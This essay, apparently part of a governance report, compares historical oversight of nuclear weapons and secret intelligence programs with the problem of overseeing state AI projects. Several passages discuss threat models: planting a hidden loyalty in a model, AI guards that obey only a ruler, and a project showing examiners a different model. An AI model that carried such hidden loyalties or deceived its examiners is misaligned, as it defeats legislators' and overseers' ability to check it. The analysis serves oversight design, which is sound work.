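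It is harder to establish who held the finished warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *12th Main Directorate* (2000) describes the Defense Ministry directorate that keeps Russia's central warhead stores, and traces it to a merger between the First Main Directorate and a Defense Ministry department after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. That account seems to conflict with the First Main Directorate's move into the new ministry in 1953.

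The CIA (1963) recorded a different version from an informant, who said that the army's Chief Artillery Directorate was responsible for storing and transporting warheads, while the KGB, the successor to Beria's security police, guarded the depots and escorted the shipments. One informant's account is weak evidence of how the whole system worked, but if he was right, Soviet leaders used the secret police to watch the army's bombs, a job the United States gave to a civilian agency.

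An arrangement like this fails if the two services take the same side. In August 1991 the defense minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and cut off his communications. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* reports that the Russian prosecutor Valentin Stepankov found that the top generals and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces and did not need Gorbachev's approval for a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes Soviet procedure as meant to keep the supreme commander from ordering a first strike alone. That procedure did not protect against generals acting without him.

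### Who directs AI in China

China's best-known AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are private companies, and China officially divides authority over them among many bodies. The Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to direct research policy, and the science ministry does its staff work. A separate Party commission, chaired by China's leader, Xi Jinping, directs internet policy. Its office is also a state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, so the same officials act for both Party and government. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030 and made the national planning agency responsible for coordination.

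These bodies have several ways to control private laboratories. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services for the public must uphold "core socialist values". Developers whose services could sway public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not apply to systems that a developer uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a powerful model that a laboratory kept for itself or built only for officials, which is the kind most useful for capture.

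The Party and the state can also influence companies from within. The Party's constitution requires a Party organization in any firm with three or more Party members. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a major AI developer, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization and citizen to assist state intelligence work. Regulators can also act quickly. In November 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start.

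All of this is on the public record, but none of these rules names an official who can order a private laboratory to start a training run or hand over its model weights. The intelligence law and what happened to Ant strongly suggest that China's leaders could get either if they insisted. The evidence that they already direct the laboratories' daily work is much weaker. A board seat or a Party cell gives officials a way to influence a laboratory, but it does not show how often they use it.

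Party and state bodies have the formal power to remove Xi. The Central Committee elects the Party's general secretary. The National People's Congress, the legislature, elects and can dismiss the president and the chairman of the state's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Xi holds all three posts. In 2018 the Congress voted 2,958 to two to abolish the limit on presidential terms.

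Deng Xiaoping forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. He chaired the Central Military Commission and outranked them in practice. Xi Jinping, the current general secretary, chairs the commission himself and has been removing the generals beneath him. The Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, in October 2025, and the Defense Ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, its most senior vice-chairman, in January 2026.

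### Rivals who report to the same ruler

Oversight by many agencies probably makes it harder for a subordinate to capture Chinese AI. A minister or laboratory director who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in a model would have to deceive the internet regulator, the state security service, the Party's discipline inspectors and the Party members on the laboratory's own staff. Any of them might gain by reporting him. Beria's project was more exposed to such capture because the 1945 decree stopped other agencies from even asking questions.

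But the Chinese agencies all report to the Party leadership. If Xi ordered a laboratory to make its models loyal to him, the inspectors would have nobody above him to tell. Courts answer to the Party, no opposition party can hold hearings, and censors control the press, so the public would probably not find out, and could do little if it did.

The Soviet elite removed dangerous men only to protect itself, and only with armed help. The army made Beria's arrest possible in 1953, and the KGB played a decisive part when the leadership removed Khrushchev in 1964. Soviet citizens had no say either time. Both times, the plotters needed officers and guards willing to turn against the man they served. If those guards were AI systems trained to obey only the ruler, even his colleagues would lose this way of removing him.

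## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

From 1946 to 1977, Congress left the oversight of American nuclear weapons and nuclear power largely to a joint committee of 18 of its members, which became one of the most powerful committees in its history. Unlike the agencies that watch one another in China, which all answer to one ruler, the committee did not answer to the president, who could neither appoint nor dismiss its members.

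### What Congress knew during the war

In 1944 Congress authorized $800 million for the Manhattan Project, though most members didn't know they were paying for a bomb. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the money was in an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood. The reporter Catie Edmondson, who tried to reconstruct the secret meetings about the project, counts seven such legislators in *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), including the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn.

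According to Robert Patterson (1945) of the War Department, the department funded the project from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". When it needed more money, he and General Marshall testified off the record to a House subcommittee. They mentioned the project in general terms and said that it was the reason for the large sums.

The leaders then told other members that the money was for the war effort and was not to be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Senator Harry Truman asked about the project's expenses, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation. The few legislators who knew about the project could in theory have refused the money. But they had no staff working on the project and no legal right to information about it,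 so they had to rely on what the War Department told them.

### The committee's design

The wartime arrangement may have been a model for the Joint Committee. In a 1961 study quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal noted that four committee chairmen had acted as an informal joint committee during the war and had kept the secret. They thought this success might have influenced the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act.

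The Act created a committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. The Speaker chose the House members, and the Senate's president pro tempore chose the senators. Members had no term limits. A seat did not count against a senator's other committee assignments, so few members left.

The committee received every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy and could send its own bills to both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that power. A statute required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so the commission could not ignore this duty as easily as a resolution of Congress.

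Senator Arthur Vandenberg had already argued for a small committee in 1945, when the Senate set up a temporary one. He thought a large committee would scatter responsibility and the executive branch would more readily trust a small one with secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many members disliked the new commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but worried that the country would be less safe without it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease explains why so many accepted such a strong committee to oversee the commission.

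### How the powers worked

The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began to press the commission to expand its programs. Much of its influence came from information that other legislators did not have. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. When the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the overseas weapons were, he sought a seat on the Joint Committee. He joined in 1971 and got the numbers.

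In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department, too, to keep the committee informed. The committee's report said that this duty covered pending matters as well as final decisions. Congress also let the committee classify information that originated in its own work. The committee kept numbered files of secret documents, including transcripts of its closed sessions. These files helped it protect secrets, but they also gave it control over what the rest of Congress could learn. Power Magazine says the committee could reveal or conceal secret testimony at will.

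A 1946 law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. The Joint Committee could hire whatever experts it considered necessary and averaged about 20 staff. It could also borrow people and facilities from the agencies it oversaw, and its consultants included weapons scientists and military officers. This gave it the expertise to question the commission, but also made the division of authority between the two bodies less clear. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which body decided what.

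The committee's control of legislation was nearly as strong. It sent identical reports to the House and the Senate, and if the two chambers passed different versions of a bill, committee members negotiated the final version. Only four of the commission's annual authorization bills needed this step between 1958 and 1977. The commission at first had permanent authority to run its programs, but it needed the committee's approval for new construction from 1954 and for all its activities from 1963.

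The committee's senators also held the confirmation hearings for commissioners, which became important after Lewis Strauss took over as the commission's chairman in 1953. Strauss, who also advised President Eisenhower, withheld some information because he thought sharing it would compromise his confidential advice. Senator Clinton Anderson led the committee's fight against him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how the commission should work. McCone later opposed the budget policies of Eisenhower, who had appointed him.

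The committee could not dismiss a commissioner, but one who wanted a quiet term had good reason to please it.

Waiting periods gave the committee time to object before the executive branch acted. From 1951 the commission had to put any proposed exchange of secret atomic data with another country before the committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. Later amendments applied similar rules to some decisions about secrecy, long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors. In 1954 Congress extended the waiting requirement to military agreements with allies. In 1958 it doubled the wait for those agreements to 60 days and gave itself a legislative veto over them. If both chambers passed a resolution of disapproval within the 60 days, the agreement could not take effect, and the president could not veto the resolution.

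The 1958 provision required a vote of both chambers, a narrower power than the one Power Magazine describes, in which the committee itself could nullify the actions of the White House and the military. But most members of Congress had little information except what the committee gave them, and the committee often got its way just by threatening a veto. An agreement to share nuclear information with Italy shows how slow the process could be. Documents in the committee's 1961 hearing record show that officials submitted the agreement to Eisenhower in August 1960. He sent it to Congress on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office, and the committee was still preparing its hearing in March.

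### The inspection of American weapons in Europe

In the late 1950s the United States began supplying nuclear weapons for the forces of its NATO allies. The law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. In 1958 defense officials assured the committee that they would keep the nuclear parts separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them.

On 2 February 1960 the committee questioned officials in a closed session about weapons for allies, and a New York newspaper reported on the session the next morning. James Ramey recalls in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the leak led to a discussion at Eisenhower's press conference and a public statement from Anderson, then the committee's chairman. Anderson reminded the president that sharing weapons with allies would require a change in the law.

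In January 1960, NATO's supreme commander, an American general, decided to put strike forces on Quick Reaction Alert, with complete nuclear weapons on allied aircraft and missiles. The committee learned of the decision only after the procedures had taken effect in July.

In November and December, five members led by Representative Chet Holifield visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries with a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Joint Committee's 1962 transcript of a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, records Holifield's later account of what they found. He said the United States had technical custody of the weapons but for practical purposes had handed them over to friendly nations. Armed aircraft stood on runways under foreign guard. One base depended on commercial telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Holifield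 worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers might seize the weapons.

The members also objected to the legal argument behind the arrangements. The law prohibited foreign "possession" of American weapons, but officials preferred the term American "custody", which did not appear in the law. NATO headquarters defined custody as enough American control that someone would have to use force to take a weapon without permission, but did not specify how much force. For some missiles, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), American custody consisted only of holding one of the two keys needed for a launch.

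Many of the arrangements were also agreements between military services, which the executive branch did not submit to Congress. In its report, the subcommittee accused the State and Defense departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. It said the departments should ask Congress to change the law if they wanted to continue the alerts. It also rejected the idea that Defense could meet its duty to inform the committee by answering questions after the committee had found out for itself.

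The most important practical recommendation was to put locks on the weapons in NATO Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, had suggested an electronic device that would keep a weapon unusable until Americans released it. The commission's laboratories began developing it soon after the members returned.

The report reached the new president, John F. Kennedy, in early 1961, while his staff were reviewing nuclear policy. In February the commission delayed Eisenhower's last order to spread more weapons so that Kennedy could review it. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a directive that Kennedy's White House issued on 6 April on protecting weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. In May Kennedy let most of Eisenhower's order proceed but held back additional weapons for allied forces.

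Opinions about the danger differed. A task force under General Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended measures to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on weapons security and that the Pentagon should look into it further.

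In spring 1962 Kennedy decided to resume supplying weapons for allied forces. One of his conditions was that the Pentagon give top priority to locks on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that officials briefed senior committee members on 1 May, after Kennedy spoke with Holifield.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then gave him five options, which appear in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The smallest covered only the Jupiters and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and could be finished by June 1963. The largest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether for allied or American forces, and would take until August 1964. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops,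 but he warned that they could not fully protect a weapon seized by an organized group. On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest program, for which the administration requested $23.3 million.

The committee had worried about foreign officers, but Kennedy extended the protection to weapons held by American officers, which was more than Holifield wanted. In September Holifield told Lemnitzer that locks might cause delays and were unnecessary on American ships or on weapons completely in American hands. Lemnitzer was also reluctant to lock those weapons.

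The inspection still succeeded. According to the Pentagon's custody history, the report may have been the "decisive blow" in the military's loss of control over nuclear weapons. The members had the authority to visit the bases, the expertise to understand what they saw and a physicist who could propose a remedy. But they could not order the locks, and they were lucky that a new president was looking for ways to tighten control. The duty to keep the committee informed had not been enough on its own, since officials put the alerts into effect before the members found out.

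Secrecy also limited what the committee could achieve. Nearly two years after the trip, Holifield told Lemnitzer that most of Congress still believed the executive branch was obeying the law when it was evading it. He said the committee could not keep faith with its colleagues if it accepted this. But he said this in a closed session, and he assured the general that the committee had not publicized the matter.

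### A promoter of what it oversaw

The committee promoted atomic energy as well as overseeing it. Green and Rosenthal thought its "positive sense of mission" set it apart more than its legal powers did. Its members wanted more nuclear weapons, nuclear submarines and nuclear power, and they repeatedly pushed the more cautious commission to move faster. They also defended the commission against critics elsewhere in Congress. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine program, had within the committee.

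This enthusiasm was a problem for reactor safety. The commission was supposed both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it, and a skeptical committee might have corrected that conflict of interest. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers said they lacked the information to be confident that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission let construction begin anyway and did not publish the advisers' report. Anderson objected strongly to this secrecy. But that same year, Holifield and another committee member, Senator Albert Gore, sponsored a bill for the government to build power reactors itself, because they thought private companies were moving too slowly. The House rejected the bill.

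The committee responded to the dispute with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, named after two of its members. The Act made the safety advisers a permanent statutory body and required the commission to publish their reports on reactor applications, which was an improvement. It also protected the industry from the cost of a disaster. A commission study that year estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Act capped total compensation for an accident at $560 million, most of it from the government. Companies might not have built reactors without this protection. That was a reason to ask whether the reactors were safe enough, but the committee had already decided that the country needed them.

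The committee's record on fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests, was more mixed. It held long public hearings in 1957 and 1959 that included scientists who disagreed with the commission. Ramey, who had directed the committee's staff, also mentions an attempt to suppress information that suggested somewhat greater hazards from fallout. In 1959 Anderson released a Pentagon letter indicating that radioactive material from tests was returning to earth faster than the commission had claimed. The committee could therefore expose bad news when its leaders chose to, but it did not consistently oppose testing. In 1962 Holifield, who had chaired the 1957 hearings, reminded Lemnitzer how hard the committee had worked to assemble the facts and requirements for resuming nuclear tests.

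The same features that made the committee powerful made this failure hard to correct. Its members shared a purpose and rarely disagreed in public, so Congress usually accepted their proposals. They controlled the secret information, and for most of the period Appropriations was the only other committee with any say over atomic energy, so a legislator who suspected that the committee was too close to the industry had almost no way to check. By the early 1970s the most searching questions about reactor safety came from outside groups, who cross-examined the commission's engineers at public hearings on emergency cooling systems.

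### Abolition and the end of the legislative veto

As public concern about reactors grew, some members of the committee began to question its commitment to nuclear power. The committee's hold over the commission also weakened. In 1973 the commission's new chair, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganized the staff without the committee's approval, which its members had expected her to seek. They were divided over whether to resist, and the reorganization went ahead.

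In 1974 Congress replaced the commission with two agencies, one to regulate nuclear power and one to carry out energy research. The House also gave another committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Democrats who wanted more attention to public health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons led the effort to abolish the committee.

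The Congressional Research Service dates the abolition to 5 August 1977, and the law, Congress (1977), received final approval on 20 September. *42 USC 2258* transferred the committee's role to whichever House and Senate committees had jurisdiction over each subject. This ended the committee's monopoly, which had protected the nuclear industry from criticism. It also left no single group of legislators with the same combination of expertise, secret information and control over legislation.

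Congress could create such a committee again, but it could not restore the legislative veto. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a House resolution that overruled the immigration authorities' decision to let a student stay in the United States after his visa expired. The Supreme Court held that the House was in effect making law, which the Constitution requires both chambers to pass and present to the president to sign or veto. The 1958 rule on military agreements required both chambers to vote but left out the president, so it would fail the same test.

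The decision did not forbid waiting periods, so Congress could still require the head of a state-run AI project to notify a committee 30 days before changing whose instructions a model follows. If the committee objected but the president supported the change, Congress would have to pass a new law to stop it, and would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Congress could also refuse to fund the project the following year, but by then the changed model might already be in use.

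## Special access programs and briefings to the Gang of Eight

The duty to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" became a model for later laws. *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum (Cumming, 2006), traces today's rule on intelligence activities to that phrase. But no committee now has the Joint Committee's powers. Several defense panels oversee secret military programs, two intelligence committees oversee spying and covert action, and in the most sensitive cases the executive branch may tell only a few congressional leaders.

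### Secret military programs

A special access program is a classified program with tighter limits on access than its level of secrecy would normally require. Even someone with a top secret clearance has no access until an official "reads them in". Congress wrote the reporting rules for the Pentagon's programs in 1987, as section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code.

The section requires the secretary of defense to submit two annual reports. One, due by 1 March, gives the total budget request for special access programs and, for each program, a brief description, the main milestones, past spending and expected costs. The other, due by 1 February, lists each new program and explains why it needs special access. Both go to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber and to the Appropriations subcommittees on defense.

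In 1990 Congress added a stronger rule that bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after these committees receive notice of it. The committees cannot veto the program, but they can object during those 30 days.

The secretary can omit information from the reports, case by case, if the secretary decides that including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give the information, and the reasons for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each panel, at most twelve people. The waiver does not cover the 30-day notice, but the section does not specify what that notice must contain, so a program's name and a sentence about its purpose might be enough.

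The duty to send the two annual reports ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note printed with the law in the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, although the wording was still in the code in August 2026. The note does not list the 30-day rule as ended. A newer provision of the U.S. Code bars the secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs that the committees could already see when the defense act for 2022 became law. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* (2020) sets similar reporting rules for the Energy Department agency that builds nuclear weapons.

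### Covert action

A covert action is an attempt by the government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The rules are in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

Before any covert action begins, the president must sign a finding, a written statement that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding must name every agency with a significant role and disclose whether outsiders such as a foreign government will take part. It cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute. The law also forbids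 covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

The president must normally report a covert action finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. If the president decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to tell fewer people, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight: the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The law does not define extraordinary circumstances, and the president alone decides whether they exist.

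The president doesn't need approval from any of the eight members for a covert action. Senator Howard Baker made sure that the 1980 law creating the Gang of Eight exception stated this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The members can object, and a president might hesitate to ignore them. They can also press their committees not to refill the CIA's contingency fund, which usually pays for the start of a covert action, but the action may be over by the time that money runs out.

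### The surveillance program of 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director of central intelligence asked the National Security Agency (NSA) whether it could do more against terrorism. The NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, replied that it could do nothing more under its existing authority. On 4 October President George W. Bush expanded that authority, and the NSA began intercepting international communications in which one party appeared to have links to al-Qaeda, without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required. It also collected phone and internet records in bulk, which show who contacted whom but not what they said. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days.

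On 25 October 2001, Hayden and White House officials gave the first congressional briefing to the leaders of the two intelligence committees, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. The NSA counted 17 briefings before the program became public in December 2005, according to the inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Participants often described these as Gang of Eight briefings, but the party leaders were usually absent. Emptywheel's blog post *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008), which links to the official list of briefings, dates the first briefing for all eight to 10 March 2004.

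Even a briefing for all eight would probably have broken the law. Cumming concluded that the program appeared to be intelligence collection, and the Gang of Eight exception covers only covert action. If so, the White House should have informed all members of both committees. The administration could answer that the law also required "due regard" for protecting intelligence sources and methods, and that committee leaders had accepted narrow briefings before. But when Congress explained that clause, it described withholding sensitive details and did not explicitly recognize a right to hide a whole program.

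Senator Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate committee in January 2003. His staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard about the program on 17 July, but emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008) reports that he attended a briefing on 29 January. After the July meeting, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor an attorney, and that because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The program reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project whose funding the Senate voted to block the next day. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

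The executive branch had set conditions that kept Rockefeller from consulting anyone. Jane Harman, his counterpart on the House committee, recalled that she could not discuss the program even with her committee's other members or professional staff. Cumming found no law restricting how committee leaders shared such information with their members. Both committees' rules gave every member access to any papers the committee received, but a spoken briefing might not produce any. Rockefeller might have been within his rights to tell his colleagues, but he would have had to defy the White House over a secret counterterrorism program without legal advice.

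When Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, told reporters that he was "puzzled" by it and that a senator had tools to act on such concerns (The Washington Times, 2005). Roberts was right that Rockefeller had options, such as fighting the program's funding or pressing for a secret session of the Senate. Hayden also told the inspectors general that no member had ever suggested stopping the program. But Rockefeller did not understand the program well enough to judge whether to oppose it.

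Officials gave the members misleading information. They assured Harman that the most senior people in the Justice Department conducted a full legal review every 45 to 60 days. In fact, a single lawyer, John Yoo, had written the legal analysis, and his superior did not know about the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft signed the renewals, but the White House would not let him bring in his deputy or chief of staff. It did not clear the NSA's inspector general for the program until August 2002.

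### How the program changed

Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, who took over his work, found that his memoranda described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. Yoo had also argued that Congress did not mean FISA to cover wartime surveillance, but did not mention that FISA allowed warrantless surveillance for only 15 days after a declaration of war. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy, James Comey, was acting attorney general and refused to approve the next renewal.

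On the afternoon of 10 March, the White House called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting. It invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard about the department's objections from the officials who wanted to overrule it. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said that the leaders' consensus was to continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Senator Tom Daschle denied that there had been one, although Pelosi's spokesman accepted that most of those present had supported the program.

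That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the renewal. Ashcroft described his legal concerns and told them that Comey was the attorney general. Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's certification instead. Hayden then had to decide whether the NSA would carry out an order that the Justice Department had not approved. He told the NSA Inspector General that he went ahead because of the program's value, the advice of the NSA's own lawyers, and the support of the members he had briefed the day before. The briefing was meant to let Congress check the program, but it helped persuade Hayden to continue it.

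Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush on 12 March, and Bush's response made Comey think that the president's staff had not fully informed him of the objections. On 19 March Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet records in bulk, and the NSA stopped a week later. In July the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, approved an order that restored essentially the same authority, but specified which data links the NSA could use and limited how many people could see the records.

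The other parts of the program continued under the president's authority. After *The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, one telephone company said it would prefer a court order compelling it to hand over its records. The court issued one in May 2006. Orders covering the content of communications followed in January 2007, and Bush let his last authorization expire on 1 February. The new order for foreign targets cut the number of phone numbers and addresses under surveillance from 11,000 to 3,000. Congress replaced that order with a temporary law in August 2007 and a permanent one in 2008.

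Publicity also helped the overseers. Once Bush had confirmed the program, Harman felt free to call a former CIA general counsel, who gave her the first hint that it did not comply with FISA. She asked for a briefing for her whole committee, but Cheney refused. The full committees received one in May 2006, when Bush needed the Senate to confirm Hayden as director of the CIA. Roberts had insisted on it before the hearing, according to his office's *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee to be Briefed*. The Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given* reported that the administration had briefed only 31 members in all until then.

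The officials who forced the change in 2004 had read the legal memoranda, knew what the NSA was doing and could refuse to sign. Members of the Gang of Eight had none of these advantages. Their strongest advantage was that the president could not dismiss them, but this was of little use while he controlled what they knew.

### The CIA's search of the Senate's computers

The intelligence committees have more power when they investigate than when they are briefed, but they may still depend on the agency they are investigating. The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002. For four years it briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee. The other members heard about the program in September 2006, a few hours before President Bush announced it.

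In a speech to the Senate, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, the committee's chair described what happened next (Feinstein, 2014). In 2007 the press revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Hayden, by then the agency's director, said its written cables were an adequate record and let the committee's staff read them. The cables described far harsher treatment than the CIA had reported. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

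The committee wanted the documents in its own offices, but the CIA insisted that Senate staff read them at a building the agency leased in northern Virginia, on a separate computer network that CIA technicians ran. The agency promised that those technicians would not share information from the network with other CIA personnel unless the committee agreed. Contractors read each of the 6.2 million pages before releasing it, and the documents came without an index.

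In 2010 the staff noticed that documents were missing. CIA personnel first denied removing any, then blamed contractors, then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. Feinstein learned that the agency had twice taken back documents, a total of about 920 documents or pages. The CIA apologized and promised not to do it again.

That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that acknowledged serious wrongdoing. Most of these drafts later disappeared from the network too. When the CIA disputed parts of the committee's 6,300-page study in 2013, the staff saw that the agency's internal review had accepted some of the points it was now disputing. They took a printed portion of the review to a safe in the Senate.

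On 15 January 2014, CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein that his personnel had searched the committee's computers, including a drive that held its internal work and messages. The CIA suspected that committee staff had obtained the review improperly. Feinstein replied that they had found it with the CIA's own search tool. The CIA's acting general counsel then reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the detention program, and the study mentioned him more than 1,600 times.

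Feinstein was a party to the dispute, but that July the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's network, and Brennan apologized. The committee published a long summary of its study in December. The committee succeeded because it had years to work, its own staff, and a copy of a crucial document in a safe that the CIA did not control.

### Leaks, speed and proposed reforms

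Officials defend narrow briefings mainly as a protection against leaks. They told Harman's group that terrorists would abandon the communications channels if they learned of the program, and that this had happened before. The other argument is that when the government must act quickly, the practical alternative may be to tell nobody in Congress, and telling eight people is better than that. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter did not tell the intelligence committees in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, so that somebody in Congress would know. Congress created the Gang of Eight exception later that year.

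Neither argument justifies what happened after 2001. Speed can excuse a delay of days, and the law already lets a president act first and inform the full committees afterward "in a timely fashion", but the surveillance program ran for four years before it became public. The risk of leaks is a better reason to exclude dozens of legislators than to stop the few who are briefed from consulting a cleared lawyer and an engineer. Senator Specter, a former member of the Gang of Eight, also doubted in a speech that administrations told the group very much (*Congressional Notification Under the National Security Act*, 2006).

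The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform their full committees, under procedures that the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the committees' rules included such procedures, except perhaps some that the executive branch had insisted on. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee proposed a bill that would have let each committee, instead of the president, decide who attended a briefing, under its own written rules. President Barack Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and Congress passed a milder Senate version in 2010.

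Under the 2010 changes, the president must give written reasons for limiting notice of a covert action. The other committee members must receive notice of the restricted briefing and a general description of its subject. After 180 days, the president must either give them access to the finding or give the eight leaders new reasons for restricting it. The president can renew the restriction indefinitely. The committees can also demand the legal basis for a covert action, which would have been the right thing to request about the NSA program in 2003. But these rules apply to covert action, and the NSA program probably did not qualify.

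### What a member could learn about a training run

The Pentagon would have to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting a new special access program to train a frontier AI model. A training run inside an existing program would not require this wait, because the rule applies only when a program starts. An unusually large budget might reveal the run, but even a complete annual report need not include what the model could do or whose instructions it would follow.

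If an intelligence agency trained the model, it should notify both intelligence committees, because the law entitles them to notice of any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The Gang of Eight exception should not apply, since training a model is not in itself an attempt to influence events abroad, though the exception was used for the NSA program when it should not have been. The covert action law would become relevant if the government used the model in a secret foreign operation. A leader who used it against domestic opponents would be breaking that law and would be unlikely to report it in a finding.

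Congress has begun to ask for general information about advanced AI. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, including AGI, and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Members would not learn from such a policy report that a particular training run was about to begin.

In an hour's briefing, a member could learn a run's purpose, cost and expected date, and what officials said about its safety. Rockefeller's difficulty would be worse, because even an expert could not find a hidden loyalty from a description of the model. But a member would need no technical knowledge to ask some useful questions, such as who approved the run, who may use the model without its safeguards, and whether any tester or lawyer had refused to sign. If someone had refused, the member could insist on hearing from that person directly,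 which the White House did not allow the Gang of Eight to do on 10 March 2004.

Checking the answers would require cleared experts with access to the model and its training records. If they worked on the project's own computers, they would be in the same position as Feinstein's staff, because the project could see which tests they ran, remove records or give them a different model to examine. Congress could avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights on machines it controlled. The project would rightly object that another copy gives thieves another target.

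## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons and the president's sole launch authority

Legislators who hear about a secret program can object but usually cannot stop it. The American military uses a more direct safeguard for nuclear weapons, the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical controls. The rule applies to mechanics, couriers and launch officers, but not to the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement.

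### Who counts as the second person

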